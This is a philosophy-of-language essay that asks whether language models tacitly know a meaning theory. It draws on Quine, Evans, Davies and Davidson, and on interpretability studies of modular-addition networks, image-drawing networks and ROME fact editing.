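Chomsky and his followers held that speakers follow rules they can't state. On this view, speakers can really be using one of two equivalent grammars and not the other. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose that one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Linguists can't find out which one speakers use by asking them, because the linguists don't yet know what their own question means. Quine suggested checking which transformations or inferences speakers accept. He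 insisted that any difference in the rules implicitly guiding speakers must affect what they would observably do. Evans later raised a similar problem about two theories of meaning that have the same theorems.

A truth theory fits a language model, in Quine's sense, if the theory's theorems match the model's answers. Finding out whether anything inside the model works the way the theory does requires studying what causes those answers. Linguists in 1970 could not search a speaker's brain for a grammar, but researchers can examine every weight in an artificial network and alter any part of it. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks that perform a simple kind of arithmetic.

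### Addition on a clock face

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because counting starts again after twelve. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. For any whole number p, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. If p = 113 and a and b each range from 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a complete lookup table would fit in a short book and, unlike Block's machine, would be easy to build.

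In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and had to give the answer. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the sums, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but still did badly on the others. It got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

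Nanda and his colleagues then worked out how the trained network added. It uses trigonometry, in three steps:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle, a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
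3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and the answer with the highest score wins.

Millière and Buckner describe this as representing the numbers as rotations and combining them. On the twelve-hour clock, where w is 30 degrees, 8 becomes a turn of 240 degrees and 6 a turn of 180. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the hand ends at 2. The score for 2 is cos(360°) = 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

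With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer and its neighbours can have almost equal scores. For the smallest angle, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score about 0.998. The network added up the scores from five different angles. All five scores are high at the right answer, while at other answers they tend to cancel out.

The researchers checked this account by interfering with the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with values from a trigonometric formula, and the network's accuracy didn't change. When they removed the five key frequencies, which correspond to the five angles, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, performance improved slightly. These results are strong evidence that the trigonometry causes the answers and doesn't merely fit them.

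In *Progress measures for grokking*, Nanda's group also traced how the algorithm developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric circuit, a general method of addition, but its measured performance on both the training and test sums stayed flat and so didn't reveal the change. Then a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers, and performance on the test sums rose suddenly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly distinguishes a memorising circuit from a generalising one in networks trained on this task.

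### A second way to add

The trigonometric algorithm is now known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Two of these networks reached perfect accuracy with different algorithms. A standard transformer used the Clock, and a similar network whose attention could not vary with the input used one the researchers named the Pizza.

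Like the Clock, the Pizza algorithm starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on the same line through the centre. The circle therefore divides into slices, and the slice that contains the halfway point determines the answer. The two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

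Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on the difference between the two numbers. On the twelve-hour clock, four sums that all equal 2 give the correct answer these scores:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm can't do the last sum. The numbers 10 and 4 lie opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which isn't in any slice. The centre is also halfway between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Modulo an odd number such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles at once, so that pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

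The difference between the networks became obvious when Zhong and his colleagues removed some of the circles. With three circles left, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4 per cent. With only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on how far apart the numbers were.

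Which algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. Clock requires the network to multiply, which attention makes possible, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other components compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a separate study of how networks learn modular addition, also found the Pizza algorithm. Networks can also learn other algorithms, since only about a third of the single-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clear circles.

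Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one depends on how abstractly one describes them. As its title indicates, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) is about a single, more abstract algorithm. A shared algorithm is plausible because both networks place numbers on circles and both formulas contain the term cos(w(a + b − c)). But a description that covers both networks has to leave out the factor that explains why only one of them has trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

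All these networks satisfy the specification "outputs a + b mod p", and so does a printed table. Modular addition has finitely many possible inputs, so a record of answers can cover them all, but even a complete record of correct answers doesn't show how the system finds them. Ordinary addition raises a further problem because it has infinitely many cases. Saul Kripke argued that no finite record of someone's answers shows that she is adding rather than following some other rule.

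### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that take the position of a point and return its colour. Running such a network on every point produces an image that shows all of the network's outputs for those points, much as a full table of sums shows all of an adding network's outputs.

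One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed a user fifteen images, the user chose one or more as parents, and software produced the next generation with small changes. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and his colleagues then took a network with the same layout but random weights. They trained it to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and the two images look the same.

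Each neuron's activity across all the points also forms an image, so the researchers could see how each network builds its picture. In the Picbreeder network, left and right already mirror each other in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the activity is patchy and disordered, and becomes symmetrical only in the final output. The paper calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately when one mechanism could serve both, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

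The researchers then varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the picture usually still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern. The researchers selected the examples they printed, but they describe them as representative and published the whole set. They also examined combinations of neurons in the trained network, in case these looked more orderly, and changed many weights at once in random directions. They still found disorder.

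Kumar and his colleagues conclude that the trained network draws a perfect skull without understanding its symmetry. Their experiment supports this conclusion less directly than it supports the claim that the two networks differ in structure. Changing a weight produces a new network, so the experiment mainly shows what each network could easily become. That matters a great deal for learning, because training works by changing weights. But someone who thinks of competence as what a system can do now could say that both networks have the same competence, since each can draw one skull.

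Kumar's group suspects that large models have the same defect. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator always succeeded when they asked for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but always failed when they asked for an ape doing the same. They infer that the model has separate procedures for human and ape hands, though poor knowledge of ape hands might also explain the failure. They admit that the defect is hard to detect from a model's outputs. GPT-3 got a simple sum right when it was about pencils but wrong when it was about chickens. GPT-4 got both right, but that could be because it has one procedure for adding or because it just covers more cases.

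*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) generalises this hypothesis. Many different representations count as equivalent if we compare only their outputs, but fewer do if they must also agree about the effects of interventions. Fractured representations can match better ones on every observation and still differ from them once someone intervenes.

### Whether more tests would reveal the difference

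A behaviourist can reply that these systems don't behave alike, and that the testers stopped too soon to see the difference. A network that has memorised its training sums gives the same answers as one that can add until someone tests it on a sum outside the training set. The requests for apes with extra thumbs were also behavioural tests. Both cases meet Quine's demand that a difference in implicit guidance show up in dispositions to behave.

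The reply applies even to the Clock and Pizza networks, which both get all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right. A tester could also record the score each network gives to the correct answer, not just which answer comes first. Zhong and his colleagues found that these scores alone distinguish the two networks. Their measure is close to 0 if the score depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers, and closer to 1 if it doesn't. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. A tester could also give the skull networks positions outside the picture, where training did not force them to agree.

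Still, the scores showed only that the Pizza network wasn't using the Clock algorithm. To explain the pattern, the researchers had to work out what it did instead. Other evidence came from removing circles or changing weights, which isn't behavioural evidence in the ordinary sense. A behaviourist could call the effects of these changes behaviour too, but she would then be testing the system's internal organisation as well as its responses to inputs. A behavioural specification doesn't cover those effects, and it leaves open how a system would generalise beyond the specified cases and where it would fail if damaged.

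Block's argument is unaffected, because he stipulated that no conversation within the time limit could expose his machine. For real systems, the behaviourist is probably right that most important internal differences would show up in some test. But a test that distinguishes two systems doesn't by itself show that they differ in competence. It would be odd to say that the Clock network can add and the Pizza network can't, or that Block's Martians can't think.

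The more important contrast is with a lookup table, which, if filled in from the 3,800 training sums, would have no entries for the remaining 8,900 or so. The network that Nanda and his colleagues studied learned from the same sums and could do the rest, because it learned one representation of each number and used it in every sum. A specification of the network's outputs would correctly describe its success on the sums it had not seen, but would not explain that success.

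## Tacit knowledge of a meaning theory

The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that people understand new sentences much as the adding network did new sums, by reusing what they have learned about the parts. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he argued that a theory of meaning can explain a speaker's competence if its axioms for words correspond to separate states inside her, and these states cause her to understand sentences as she does. She need not be aware of the states or able to put the axioms into words. Evans called this tacit knowledge of the theory.

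Wright reports that philosophers hoped a theory of meaning would help to explain how people can learn a language in a finite time and understand sentences they have never met. This sounds like a task for psychologists. Wright describes how philosophers and scientists might share it. Philosophers would work out a theory that would explain these abilities in a suitably organised speaker, and scientists would find out whether actual speakers are organised that way. This requires an account of what in a speaker would correspond to an axiom of the theory.

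### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" is true of bald people and "G" of happy ones, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

A theorist could write a truth theory for this language in two ways:

- A sentence-by-sentence theory has 100 axioms. One is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, another is that "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy, and so on through the whole list.
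- A word-by-word theory has 21 axioms. Ten state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates are true of, and one states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name refers to.

The word-by-word theory has the same form as the toy theory of Paris and Tokyo. The two theories have the same hundred theorems, so we can't tell which better describes a speaker's competence by asking her what the sentences mean.

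Evans defined tacit knowledge of an axiom by what the speaker is disposed to do. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, whenever she hears "a" with a predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate's condition holds of John. For example, if she tacitly knows that "F" is true of bald people, she will judge that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The definition for predicates works the same way, except that it assumes tacit knowledge of the names.

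This alone doesn't favour the word-by-word theory, because the other theory predicts the same judgements. Evans therefore understood a disposition as an underlying state that causes the judgements. On this reading, the sentence-by-sentence theory attributes a hundred separate states to the speaker, and the word-by-word theory attributes only twenty. Any sentence she understands involves two of the twenty, and each of the twenty is involved in ten sentences. The difference should appear when she learns sentences, loses them or corrects a mistake:

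| What happens | With a state for each sentence | With a state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| She learns ten sentences that together contain all twenty words | She understands those ten | She understands all hundred |
| An injury destroys one state | She loses one sentence | She loses the ten sentences that contain the word |
| She discovers that "F" means "bearded", not "bald" | She has to correct ten sentences separately | She corrects all ten at once |

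If the injury destroyed her states for one name and one predicate, the word-by-word theory predicts that she would lose 19 sentences rather than 20, because one sentence contains both words.

Such patterns would be good evidence, but not conclusive. A learner might work out all hundred meanings from ten sentences and then memorise each separately. She would learn as the word-by-word theory predicts but end up with a hundred states. Or her brain might store a hundred separate entries, with the ten about John next to one another, so that one small injury destroyed all ten. Evans thought a satisfactory account of the nervous system would settle the matter. Wright thinks this is a mistake, because scientists would rely on evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the nervous system to accept.

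Either way, the evidence goes beyond a behavioural specification, which covers what a competent speaker says but not how she became competent or how her competence would break down. The programmers of Block's imaginary machine, for example, would have to correct its entries about Paris one by one.

### The mirror constraint

Martin Davies developed Evans's proposal by shifting attention from dispositions to their causes. He identified tacit knowledge with the categorical basis of the dispositions, the standing structure that gives rise to them (Waights Hickman 2020, *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*). Glass, for example, is disposed to break because of its molecular structure, which it has even when nobody strikes it. On Davies's account, a speaker tacitly knows a theory if she has a causal structure that mirrors the structure of the theory's derivations.

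Philosophers call this requirement the mirror constraint. Deriving the theorem for "Fa" uses the axioms for "F" and "a" and the rule of combination, and deriving the theorem for "Ga" uses the axiom for "a" again. The constraint therefore requires a common cause in the speaker that helps to explain how she understands both sentences and the other eight that contain "a". It doesn't require her to go through the derivation in her head or to have anything there that resembles a written axiom.

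This constraint lets a theorist choose between theories that have the same theorems. If a speaker's understanding of the sentences containing a given word has a common cause, the sentence-by-sentence theory is wrong about her even though all its theorems are right, because it treats her understanding of "Fa" and "Ga" as unrelated. This gives Davies an answer to Quine's question about how a rule that merely fits behaviour differs from one that guides it.

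Wright doubted that a theorist needs axioms about words for this purpose. The theorist could keep the list of a hundred theorems and add the hypothesis that some single state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing "a". Together these would describe what the speaker understands and how her abilities depend on one another, without an axiom about what "a" refers to. A defender of Evans can reply that the hypothesis is incomplete until it includes what the state contributes. The speaker gains or loses the ability to understand the ten sentences together, but she also understands them all as being about John, and the state is supposed to explain why. A theorist who adds this has more or less restored the axiom.

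Wright also noticed that Evans spoke of twenty states although the word-by-word theory has twenty-one axioms. The remaining axiom is the rule for combining names with predicates. A speaker with Evans's dispositions for names and predicates already knows what to do with their combinations, so that rule has nothing left to describe, even though nobody could derive a theorem without it.

The mirror constraint suggests a reply, because speakers could differ in this respect. One speaker might have twenty states, with the instructions for combining "F" with a name built into her state for "F". A theory with twenty axioms would suit her best, and its axiom for "F" would be that "F" followed by a name is true if and only if the person named is bald. Another speaker might have a separate mechanism that combines any predicate with any name. If an injury destroyed only this mechanism, she would lose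 all hundred sentences at once, though the states for all her words were intact. The mirror constraint therefore implies that whether the right number of axioms is twenty or twenty-one depends on the speaker.

Wright also complains that Evans's account is circular, because it explains knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright accepts that we ordinarily think of words this way, but he expects the description of a disposition to specify what someone is disposed to do, and when. Davies's version is less vulnerable, since a scientist could identify the state for "a" as whatever is common to the causes of the speaker's understanding in those ten cases.

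### Pigeons and programmes

Wright also thought Evans's account poorly described what philosophers do. If axioms describe states that only learning and loss can reveal, theorists need data about learning and loss before they can decide which kinds of words to distinguish. But philosophers relied on their own sense of what sentences mean, and took their categories more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege.

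Wright's alternative starts from homing pigeons, which can find their way back from unfamiliar places. To explain how, we could first write a computer programme that uses information a pigeon could sense to calculate where to fly. Once someone has stated this part of the problem precisely, we can solve it without studying pigeons. We could then investigate how a physical device might run such a programme, and whether pigeons are such devices. We would not be tempted to think that the birds know the programme. Likewise, a philosopher could devise a theory for calculating the meaning of any sentence from a description of it, and leave scientists to find out whether human beings embody that theory.

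On this proposal, an axiom needn't correspond to a single disposition or physical state. Wright admitted that philosophers would have to clarify what it is for a system to embody information. This is a serious gap, because a speaker who embodied the sentence-by-sentence theory would produce the same results as one who embodied the word-by-word theory. If axioms needn't correspond to causes, it is hard to see what would make one description right and the other wrong. Some version of the mirror constraint seems necessary to fill the gap, though perhaps a looser one than Evans had in mind.

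### Whether such states are knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ruth, an English speaker who knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked. Her knowledge of the semantic theory of English is different, since she can't think about what she knows or tell anyone else. Evans went further and denied that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief.

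His argument, as Wright presents it, compares a person who believes a food is poisonous with a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. The person could act on her belief in many ways, depending on her desires and other beliefs. She could keep the food away from her family, take a little more of it each day to build up resistance, or eat just enough to get out of an obligation. The rat just avoids the food. We might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous, but calling its state a belief adds nothing to the fact that the food made it sick and it now stays away.

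Tacit knowledge of an axiom looks more like the rat's state. It leads the speaker to form beliefs about what certain sentences mean, and it seems to have no other use. Wright asks what desire could explain this use, and what else she might do with the knowledge if she wanted something different. He finds no answer. He also considers whether speakers might intend to follow the axioms rather than believe them. But a person with an intention can try and fail, or find another way to achieve the same thing, and he doubts that a speaker's relation to an axiom is anything like this.

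Waights Hickman thinks Wright's questions have straightforward answers. On this view, when Jane tells Sally that dinner is ready, Sally understands her because she knows what the words mean and what follows from combining them in that way. This knowledge is available to her as a reason, and she can use it with her other beliefs and desires for many purposes, even if she can't put all of it into words. Waights Hickman calls such knowledge implicit, and reserves "tacit" for states that a person can't use in reasoning.

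She accepts Evans's test and argues that knowledge of meaning passes it, though she could have argued that the test is too strict for knowledge people can't articulate. Her view also creates a problem for opponents. If people speak for reasons, and acting on a reason one doesn't know is irrational, then speakers who didn't know what their words meant would be irrational whenever they spoke.

Her view is most convincing for words. A poet looking for a word with two meanings, or a parent avoiding a word that would frighten a child, uses knowledge of meaning for some further purpose. It is harder to think of a use for the rule for combining names and predicates other than speaking and understanding. The causal claim holds either way, since twenty states could explain the patterns of learning and loss without being knowledge. But if they are not knowledge, they explain how the speaker's mechanism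 works, and it is less clear that they explain why the speaker is justified in taking "Fa" to mean that John is bald.

### Davies's conditions for a neural network

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies asked whether a neural network could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places Davies's notion of tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written into it, as in Cyc, an expert system with a database of rules that it retrieves as needed. A system merely conforms to a rule if the rule fits its behaviour in Quine's sense.

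A system with tacit knowledge has no written rule, but has a causal structure that matches one. Budding explains Davies's conditions with a small imaginary network. It receives prompts about tourist attractions, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and completes them with "Paris" or "Berlin". To have tacit knowledge of where the attractions are, it must satisfy three conditions:

1. Semantic description: its inputs and outputs stand for something. The network's prompts and answers do, by the ordinary conventions of English.
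2. Causal systematicity: inputs that share a semantic element go through a common internal cause. One mechanism must help to produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, however someone words it.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs share a physical property that makes the network process them through that mechanism. For example, one unit might be active whenever a prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. "Syntactic" refers here to physical properties of this kind, not to grammar.

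A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail the condition of causal systematicity. An experimenter could detect this by altering parts of the network. If the answers to prompts about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause, altering it should change all of them, whereas altering one memorised pairing should change only one answer. This is the same test as Evans's injuries, except that the experimenter can choose which part to alter.

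Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could satisfy the condition of syntactic structure. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no physical property, nothing ensures that the network processes them through the same mechanism, so there may be no common cause for the theory to describe.

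Other writers at the time also denied that networks tacitly know the rules they seem to follow. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view, due to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, on which a theory of competence describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour without the network knowing the theory. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" view, on which the network contains two systems, or one system with two aspects, one of which embodies the knowledge. The model that Kim and colleagues studied has separate machinery for syllogisms, so it seems to fit the rogue view better.

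The networks that learned modular addition also show that Davies's doubt can't apply to every neural network. Nanda's network turned the symbol for 8 into the same vector in every sum, and used one trigonometric method for all of them. It seems to satisfy all three conditions, if we let its symbols stand for numbers. But the shared vector alone would not have been enough, because the network already had one for each number while it was still memorising its training sums. Scrambling the vector for 8 could have damaged all 225 sums containing an 8 in either case, so it would not have shown whether the network was memorising or adding.

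### From word vectors to common causes

Budding accepts the conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity but thinks Davies's condition of syntactic structure is too strict. In a transformer, words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. She argues that this is enough for the model to detect that two inputs are alike and process them similarly. Her weaker condition therefore requires inputs with similar meanings to have nearby representations, rather than to share an identical property.

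However, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" do share a property at a transformer's input, as Davies required. Apart from any information about its position, a token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and context changes that vector only in the layers that follow. Davies's difficulty remains for those layers and for phrases that share no words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark by the Seine".

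In another respect, the weaker condition may demand too little. Nearness is a matter of degree, and the vectors for "Paris" and "Berlin" are likely to be near each other because both words name European capitals. But the model has to treat the words alike when asked whether they name capitals, and differently when asked which country each city is in. Nearness may help explain how a model could process similar inputs through a common mechanism, but only an experiment can show that the model does so.

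For such an experiment, Budding turns to Meng and colleagues (2022), who looked for the places where a language model stores facts. Each layer of a transformer contains, besides attention, a component called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find out which components matter for a given fact:

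1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. They corrupted its internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer.
3. They restored the original activity one place at a time, to see where this brought the right answer back.

The MLPs in the middle layers turned out to be important. Meng and colleagues proposed that they work like a key-value store, in which the key is a representation of the subject and the value is information about it. In their view, when the subject is "Space Needle", an MLP adds information about the tower, including its location, to the vector that later layers receive.

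They then tested this idea by changing the store. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), calculates a new key and value for an altered fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, and slightly changes the weights of one MLP so that it contains the new pair. The key corresponds to the last token of the subject, here "Tower". If the MLP helps cause the model's answers about where the tower is, the model should now answer "Rome".

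The edits also changed the model's answers to prompts that were not used to make them. Meng and colleagues found high generalisation, which is how often an edit carried over to paraphrases, and high specificity, which is how often it left unrelated facts alone. After an edit that changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model could describe walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding concludes that the MLP functions as a kind of common cause, and that the evidence for tacit knowledge in some language models is compelling but preliminary.

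### How much the edits show

The model did not score 100 per cent for both generalisation and specificity, as a perfectly systematic model would. As Budding points out, some edits may have missed the common cause, or the model may have no sharply separated causes. In networks with distributed representations, the same units often take part in unrelated processes, so an edit to one fact can alter others or even make the model forget much of what it has learned.

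Hase and colleagues (2023), whom Budding also discusses, raised a more serious problem. They repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places that causal tracing identified. An edit can therefore succeed without replacing the representation that normally produces the answer. It may instead add a signal strong enough to override the old one. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, with some redundancy, so that causal tracing finds only part of its cause. If so, the success of an edit is weak evidence about where the cause lies and whether there is only one.

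ROME also gives little reason to expect an edit to work in reverse. The new value depends on a key for the subject, "the Eiffel Tower". A prompt such as "The most famous landmark in Rome is the" does not contain that subject, so the edit may have no effect and the model may go on naming the Colosseum. The model could still have tacit knowledge of a rule that leads from the tower to its city, because Davies's condition applies to one pattern of inputs and outputs at a time. But a person who knows that the tower is in Rome can also use this knowledge when asked about Rome. A structure that works in only one direction would explain only some of the answers we expect from such a person.

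Even a perfect edit of this kind would not show that a model tacitly knows a theory of meaning. The Eiffel Tower's location is a fact about the tower, and English speakers can understand "the Eiffel Tower" without knowing it. If an edit makes a model answer "Rome", the natural description is that the model is now wrong about the tower, not that its words have changed meaning. Evans's theory concerns states for words. If someone altered a speaker's state for "a" so that she took it to refer to Harry, she would understand all ten sentences containing "a" differently, including those about being bald and being happy. By contrast, a good edit to the tower's location should leave the model's answers about the tower's height, age and builder unchanged.

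The experiments therefore support Budding's claim about knowledge of facts better than they would support one about knowledge of word meanings. She uses "semantic" for both, since she is interested in any representation of a fact or proposition that helps to cause a model's behaviour. To test a model for Evans's states, an experimenter could replace its internal activity for "the Eiffel Tower" with its activity for "the Brandenburg Gate" and see whether its answers about location, height and age all changed together. The answers would have to change together if the replacement were made at the input, since replacing a token's vector there amounts to typing a different word. It would be more informative to find how far into the network a single replacement still had this effect.

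The experiments Budding relies on also used GPT-J, an early language model. She thinks it reasonable to assume that more recent models have tacit knowledge too, because they perform better. But better performance is not by itself evidence of causal systematicity, since a model can also improve by memorising more. The syllogism mechanism that Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 is more relevant because it resembles Evans's rule of combination, which works with any name and predicate. It suggests that newer work can look for common causes of how a model handles sentence structure, as well as for stored facts.

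### What a matching structure leaves open

If researchers found a common cause for each word in a model, and a mechanism that combined these causes, a modest theory with axioms for those words could explain the model's answers as well as describe them systematically. It would explain why the model can answer new questions, since the model would have acquired the relevant states from other sentences. It would also support predictions about what the model would get wrong if someone damaged one of those states. The sentence-by-sentence theory supports neither the explanation nor the predictions, even if all its theorems are true.

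But the mirror constraint doesn't determine what the states are about. The toy theory and its swapped version, in which "Paris" refers to Tokyo, both have an axiom for each word and the same rule of combination, so their derivations have the same structure. A model whose causal structure mirrored one theory would mirror the other equally well. The original theory has to be the right one because of something else, such as the model's connection to Paris through its training text or the way it would use the word in new circumstances.

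Davies's condition of semantic description doesn't supply this, because it only requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings. Budding notes that Davies did not specify in detail what it takes to meet the condition, and she doesn't specify it either. For a language model, she relies on the fact that people conventionally use the words to refer to things. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out how the model gets from one meaningful sentence to another. But Bender and Koller deny that a model's words mean anything for the model, and they could accept every causal finding and keep their view.

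A matching structure also doesn't explain what it is to have a concept. The modular addition network seems to satisfy Davies's conditions for a rule about numbers, but it can't count anything or say how many tiles would cover a floor. Someone who wanted a full-blooded theory would say that these abilities are part of having the concept of a number, and would ask which abilities are part of having the concepts "capital" and "France". A common cause for every sentence containing "capital" could help explain how a model exercises such abilities only if the model has them.

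## Reading meanings from behaviour or from computation

Shared causes inside a model can explain how it gets from one sentence to another without settling what the sentences are about. Another approach is to ask which meanings, beliefs and goals would make the best sense of everything the model does. Suppose a user tells an assistant built on a language model to book a train to the capital of France, and it books a seat to Paris. We can explain this by saying that the assistant understood the request, had the information that Paris is the capital, and was trying to do what the user asked.

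This explanation also predicts that the assistant would have booked a seat to Lyon if someone had convinced it that the capital was Lyon. The same explanation works for a second assistant with quite different circuits, whereas a description of either set of circuits would leave out what the two assistants have in common. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that an account of every computation in a system might predict its actions. But he argues that people would struggle to follow that account, and that it would miss generalisations and not explain why the system acted as it did.

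The strongest case for a behavioural mapping is that it explains what a model does by giving reasons, as people explained one another's actions long before anyone knew about neurons. A list of sentence meanings can't do this alone, because a model's response to a request also depends on its other information and its goals. A defender of this case has to show that an observer can work out meanings, beliefs and goals together, from evidence that can be described without assuming any of them.

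### Davidson's interpreter

This is the task that Davidson called radical interpretation. Davidson (1973), in *Radical Interpretation*, discussed a German speaker called Kurt, whose interpreter knows no German. She can't work out what he believes without knowing what his words mean, or the reverse. But she can often tell that he holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. Davidson's method starts there:

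1. The interpreter records which sentences Kurt and his neighbours hold true, and in what circumstances.
2. She looks for logical structure. If they hold "A und B" true just when they hold both A and B true, "und" probably means "and".
3. She turns to sentences that they accept at some times and reject at others. If they hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them and not otherwise, she supposes that the sentence is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining near the speaker.
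4. She interprets the remaining sentences, such as those about history, through the words and structures they share with the sentences she already understands.

The result is a truth theory with the same form as the toy theory of Paris and Tokyo. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson, we construct such a theory to describe, systematise and explain what speakers do, whether we meet them in the field or in a supermarket queue.

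The third step relies on the principle of charity. The evidence about "Es regnet" would also fit the hypothesis that the sentence means "It is dry" and Kurt is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter rules this out by assuming that he is mostly right about what he can see. In Davidson's words, she is "holding belief constant as far as possible while solving for meaning". The encyclopedia article divides charity into a principle of coherence, which requires the speaker's attitudes to fit together rationally, and a principle of correspondence, which requires his beliefs about his surroundings to be mostly true. Charity still allows for mistakes. If Kurt once says "Es regnet" when a sprinkler is wetting his window, the interpreter can conclude that he mistook the sprinkler for rain, rather than that the sentence covers sprinklers too.

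In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compared the method to decision theory. When someone chooses a bet, her choice depends on how likely she thinks she is to win and how much she wants the prize. A theorist can't separate the two from a single choice, but can work out both by observing many choices and assuming that they are consistent. Davidson's interpreter separates belief and meaning in a similar way.

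She could take the first two steps with a language model by asking it to accept or reject sentences. The third step is harder because a model that receives only text can't observe the weather. She could show it a text that reports rain and see whether it then accepts "It is raining", but she would have to understand the text first, so her interpretation would no longer be radical. A model with a camera would give her better evidence.

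### A correct theory that gets the meanings wrong

Even if every theorem in the interpreter's theory is true, the theory may not give the meanings of the sentences. The philosopher John Foster raised this objection in 1976. *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* (Koťátko, 2025), a Czech article on Davidson and language models, illustrates it with the sentence "John is a spy". A theory might have the theorem that this sentence is true if and only if John is a spy and a certain Czech author either did or did not write a certain novel. The theorem is true because the part about the novel can't be false, but it doesn't give the sentence's meaning, since someone who says that John is a spy isn't talking about a novel.

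We can alter the toy theory in the same way by changing one axiom:

The predicate "is in France" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is in France and Tokyo either is or is not a capital.

With the altered axiom, every theorem is still true, and the theory still derives each one from the words of the sentence. The swapped theory, in which "Paris" refers to Tokyo, would have given a wrong result if Tokyo had been in Korea. But no change in the world could make the altered axiom give a wrong result, because Tokyo either is or is not a capital whatever happens.

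Ludwig answered this kind of problem by saying that an interpreter must also know that the axioms use words that translate the words they describe. Davidson had replied to Foster that the interpreter must know what a suitable truth theory states, but Foster objected that "states that" needs explaining as much as "means that" did.

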